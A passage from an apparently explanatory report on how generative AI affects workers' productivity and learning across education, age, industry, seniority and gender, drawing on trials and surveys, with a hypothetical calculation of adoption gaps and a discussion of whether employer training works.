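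Score gaps here are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary within a group. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher, so its average member did better than roughly 71% of the less educated group. With AI, the gap was 0.139 standard deviations.

| Effect of being offered AI | Less educated | More educated |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the task (standard deviations) | +1.242 | +0.834 |
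| Minutes taken, from about 10.5 without AI | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Score afterwards, without AI (standard deviations) | +0.171 | +0.071 (not significant) |

AI closed three-quarters of the gap in scores between more and less educated people. Less educated people with AI also did much better than more educated people without it. A language model graded the answers and might have favoured those written with AI, but two economics students gave similar grades when they marked a tenth of the answers by hand without knowing who had used AI.

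The trial gave no sign that AI saves less educated people more time. The more educated group saved about 15% of its time and the less educated group 9%, though the difference could be due to chance. The gap in quality between the groups did narrow, but surveys like Northeastern's measure time and don't cover quality.

Chat records show why some of the gap remained. More educated and less educated people both sent about three messages and asked for help with about the same share of the task. But the more educated gave more detailed instructions, and the less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the chatbot's text into their reply unchanged.

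### What remained without AI

Right after the task, everyone answered questions about it without the chatbot. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, about a seventh of their gain on the task itself. They still scored 0.200 standard deviations below the more educated people who had used AI. Using AI didn't leave either group worse off, but most of the benefit didn't last once people worked without the chatbot.

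Among participants who asked the chatbot for a lot of help, those who spent a long time on the task scored 0.732 on the later questions and those who finished quickly scored 0.065, even though their original answers had been equally good. Both scores are relative to people who asked for little help and finished quickly. The comparison between slow and fast workers isn't randomised, and people who take their time may be more conscientious. The later questions were also about the same problem, minutes afterwards, so they tested memory and understanding of that problem, not whether anyone had become better at solving others.

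An American trial with a longer gap supports the same conclusion. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay with or without AI. Those who used AI did better on a test without it, and still somewhat better a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. If workers behave the same way, those who paste in AI's answers will need the tool again next time.

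### Trials in which stronger people gain more

The Argentine result fits a pattern in trials within single occupations. In customer support, novices gained far more than experienced agents. In the trial with management consultants, the half who had performed worse beforehand improved by about 43%, and the other half by 17%.

There are exceptions, and Gálvez and Lombardi list several. Otis and colleagues gave entrepreneurs in Kenya an AI business assistant. On average it had no significant effect on their revenue or profit, but entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. Roldan found that stronger debaters benefited more in a university competition. Daniotti and colleagues studied records from more than 160,000 software developers and found gains mainly among experienced ones, though this was not a randomised trial.

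The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. In Argentina, the report contained everything people needed, and the problem had a definite cause that the chatbot could find. A shopkeeper in Kenya who asks how to increase sales may get ten reasonable-sounding suggestions, most of them wrong for that shop, and choosing among them takes business sense that a struggling owner may lack. AI seems to help weaker workers more when it can supply the answer, and stronger workers more when the user has to judge whether its answer is good.

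### Narrower within a task, wider across the workforce

In a hypothetical example, graduates produce 150 units of work an hour before AI and other workers produce 100. While they are using AI, graduates produce 20% more and other workers produce 40% more.

| | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour without AI | 150 | 100 |
| Gain per hour of use (γ) | 20% | 40% |
| Output per hour while using AI | 180 | 140 |
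| Adoption rate (a) | 74% | 30% |
| Share of users' hours with AI (h) | 10% | 5% |
| Gain for the whole group (G) | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Average output per hour | 152.2 | 100.6 |

The gap between graduates and other workers shrinks from 50 units to 40 while both groups are using AI, but grows from 50 to nearly 52 across all their working hours. A trial measuring only the time spent using AI would therefore show the gap narrowing, while a survey covering all working hours would show graduates pulling ahead, and both findings would be correct.

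The real figures suggest the same outcome. In Argentina, the less educated gained about 1.5 times as much on the task as the more educated. In Northeastern's survey, workers with graduate degrees are about 2.5 times as likely to use AI as high school graduates. High school graduates' larger gain per task can't make up for this gap in use unless those who use AI spend much more of their time with it than users with graduate degrees do. The comparison is rough because the countries, education groups and measures of gain all differ. Gálvez and Lombardi warn that unequal adoption in real workplaces could weaken or reverse the equalising effect. In their trial, 81% of the less educated group and 86% of the more educated group used the chatbot when it was on the same page as the task.

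Experience may widen the gap further. Bick and colleagues found that workers whose jobs include tasks that other people commonly use AI for are more likely to use it for their other tasks. An analyst who starts with a spreadsheet formula may go on to use AI for reports and meeting notes, while a hotel cleaner has no obvious task to start with. But experienced users use AI for only 0.4 more tasks than newer users, and the average worker does 4.7 tasks.

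### Age and industry

Young adults use chatbots most, but workers aged 18 to 24 are less likely to save an hour a week (25%) than those aged 25 to 44 (39%). Low adoption at work doesn't seem to be the reason, since 58% of people under 30 used AI at work in NORC's November 2025 survey, the same share as those aged 30 to 44.

The jobs that people under 25 do are a more likely explanation. Many work in shops and restaurants, and hospitality has the lowest share of workers who save time. People under 25 also work fewer hours. Someone who works ten hours a week in a café would have to save a tenth of that time to reach Northeastern's one-hour threshold, while a full-time analyst would have to save only a fortieth. The threshold therefore understates part-time workers' gains.

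Differences between industries partly reflect what workers are allowed to use a chatbot for. Only 26% of workers in health care and social assistance save an hour a week, although their work involves a lot of paperwork. Bick and colleagues found that 15% of people who prepare medical documents use AI for it, about half of what exposure scores predict, and that 4% of those who evaluate patients use it for that. They suggest privacy, regulation and liability as reasons. If they are right, changing the rules could save hospitals much more time, even without better software.

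A worker's group is a weak predictor of whether that person uses AI. In Bick and colleagues' data, the task accounts for about 11% of the variation in who uses AI for it. Adding age, education, race and sex raises this to 13%, and adding each person's general tendency to use AI raises it to 44%. Two accountants of the same age and education can easily differ more in their AI use than the average accountant and the average cashier.

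### Why executives report larger savings

Time savings rise steeply with seniority in Northeastern's survey. Cawley (2026) reports a similar divide in *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day*, where bosses say AI has shortened their day and most ordinary staff disagree.

About 80% of chief executives use AI, compared with 30% of customer service representatives, although exposure scores predict 52% for the executives and 61% for the representatives. Bick and colleagues think autonomy is part of the reason. A chief executive can decide to have a chatbot summarise a report, while a representative works with software and scripts that someone else chose. Executives also spend more of their time reading documents and preparing reports, which are among the tasks people use AI for most.

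Executives also have more control over the time they save. A director who finishes early can go home, while a clerk usually gets more work. In Northeastern's survey, 66% of workers who say almost everyone at their workplace uses AI also say their employer has expected more of them since AI became available, compared with 25% of those who say only a few people use it. Demanding employers may also be more likely to push AI, so AI may not have caused all of the difference. But higher expectations could explain why staff who work faster don't report a shorter day.

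Some of the time executives save probably becomes extra work for the assistants who check their AI-written briefings. Executives also often chose and paid for the tools, which gives them a reason to see results. When Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about their firms instead of their own day, 89% reported no effect on sales per employee.

Junior staff may end up with less access to AI, even though trials suggest that beginners have a lot to gain. In a poll by SurveyMonkey (2026) and CNBC, 35% of American workers said they would ban junior employees from using AI, and another 14% would allow it only with supervision and approval. These workers may worry that beginners won't learn the job, which is reasonable given how quickly the gains faded for students who had AI do the writing.

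### Men and women

The gender gap in chatbot use has nearly closed, but a larger gap remains in frequent use. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 39% of men and 28% of women used chatbots in 2024, and that this 11-point gap had shrunk to 3 points by February 2026.

| Measure (Pew, February 2026) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Ever use a chatbot | 50% | 47% |
| Use one for tasks at work (employed adults) | 40% | 35% |
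| Use one daily | 27% | 20% |
| Say chatbots help their productivity | 35% | 25% |

Men are about 1.35 times as likely as women to use chatbots daily, and in Northeastern's survey they are 1.4 times as likely to save at least an hour a week. So unlike the education gap, the gender gap in savings seems to come mainly from how much people use AI, not whether they use it. Part of the gap is probably due to the one-hour threshold, which is harder to reach in a part-time job, and more women work part-time. Men may also be more likely to overestimate the time they save. In Pew's survey, 22% of men and 15% of women were very or extremely confident in using chatbots, but confident users don't necessarily judge time accurately.

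The gap in use between men and women can widen in percentage points while narrowing in relative terms. In surveys that *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) analyses, frequent personal use of generative AI rose from 14.3% to 20.4% among men between 2023 and 2024, and from 9.7% to 14.7% among women. The gap widened from 4.6 to 5.7 points, but women's use grew faster in proportion. NORC found that the gap in use at work was 14 points in April 2025, 8 in August and 12 in November. With about 1,100 people in each survey, the two-point drop from April to November could easily be chance.

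Differences in their jobs don't explain why men use generative AI at work more than women, at least in Europe. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) used a 2024 survey of workers in 35 countries and found that men were 4.1 percentage points more likely to use it, or 4.4 points after allowing for occupation, computer use and the content of the job. The study notes that newer data show much smaller differences, so the gap may reflect a delay rather than a lasting difference. In Italy, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found that women were less likely to use AI and were at a disadvantage in how they used it, even after all its statistical controls. The gap in adoption was larger among older people.

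Managers may contribute to the gap between men and women in AI use. Lean In, an American organisation that supports women at work, found that managers had encouraged 37% of men and 30% of women to use AI. Among people who had used it on the job, 23% of men and 18% of women had received praise for it. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries, found that people are much more likely to use AI where employers encourage it and provide the tools. Encouragement seems to increase use, but it may also be a response to interest if managers mostly encourage people who already talk about AI.

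### Whether training works

About a third of the AI users in Northeastern's survey have had formal training from their employer. Of these, 83% save at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of other users. This comparison can't show whether the training caused the difference.

Employers don't choose whom to train at random. Suppose training has no effect, and AI users have either desk jobs, in which 90% save an hour a week, or other jobs, in which 60% do. If 77% of trained users and 23% of untrained users have desk jobs, then 83% of the trained and 67% of the untrained will save an hour. Employers would have to favour desk workers very strongly to produce the whole gap, so job type alone probably doesn't explain it. But trained users may also be keener, have better tools or work for better-run firms, and these differences would add to the effect of job type.

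The comparison also leaves out anyone who uses AI less than once a month, so workers who took the course, found AI useless and gave it up don't lower the trained users' average. The bias can also make training look less effective than it is. If a course persuades reluctant people to start using AI, they may lower that average even though the course has helped them.

After taking other factors into account, *Mind the Gap* found that encouragement and access to tools predicted whether people use AI, but training didn't. This is consistent with Northeastern's figures, because training might do little to make people start using AI but help those who already do, which would raise γ and leave a unchanged. Danish evidence can't separate the effect of training from that of encouragement, because workers there reported larger gains where employers did both (Fortune, 2025).

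A proper test would assign training at random. Anand's study of people learning a technical subject has a suitable design, in which participants take a test, are assigned at random, spend a few working days on a set programme, and are tested again. Applied to a course on using AI, this would show the effect on everyone offered a place, including those who never use the tool afterwards. The course would have to teach something specific, such as writing precise requests or checking answers before using them, both of which Anand counts as part of competence with AI.

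The researchers would also have to time people's work instead of asking how much time they save, because a trainer who spends a day telling staff how much time AI will save them could easily raise the staff's estimates without making them any faster.
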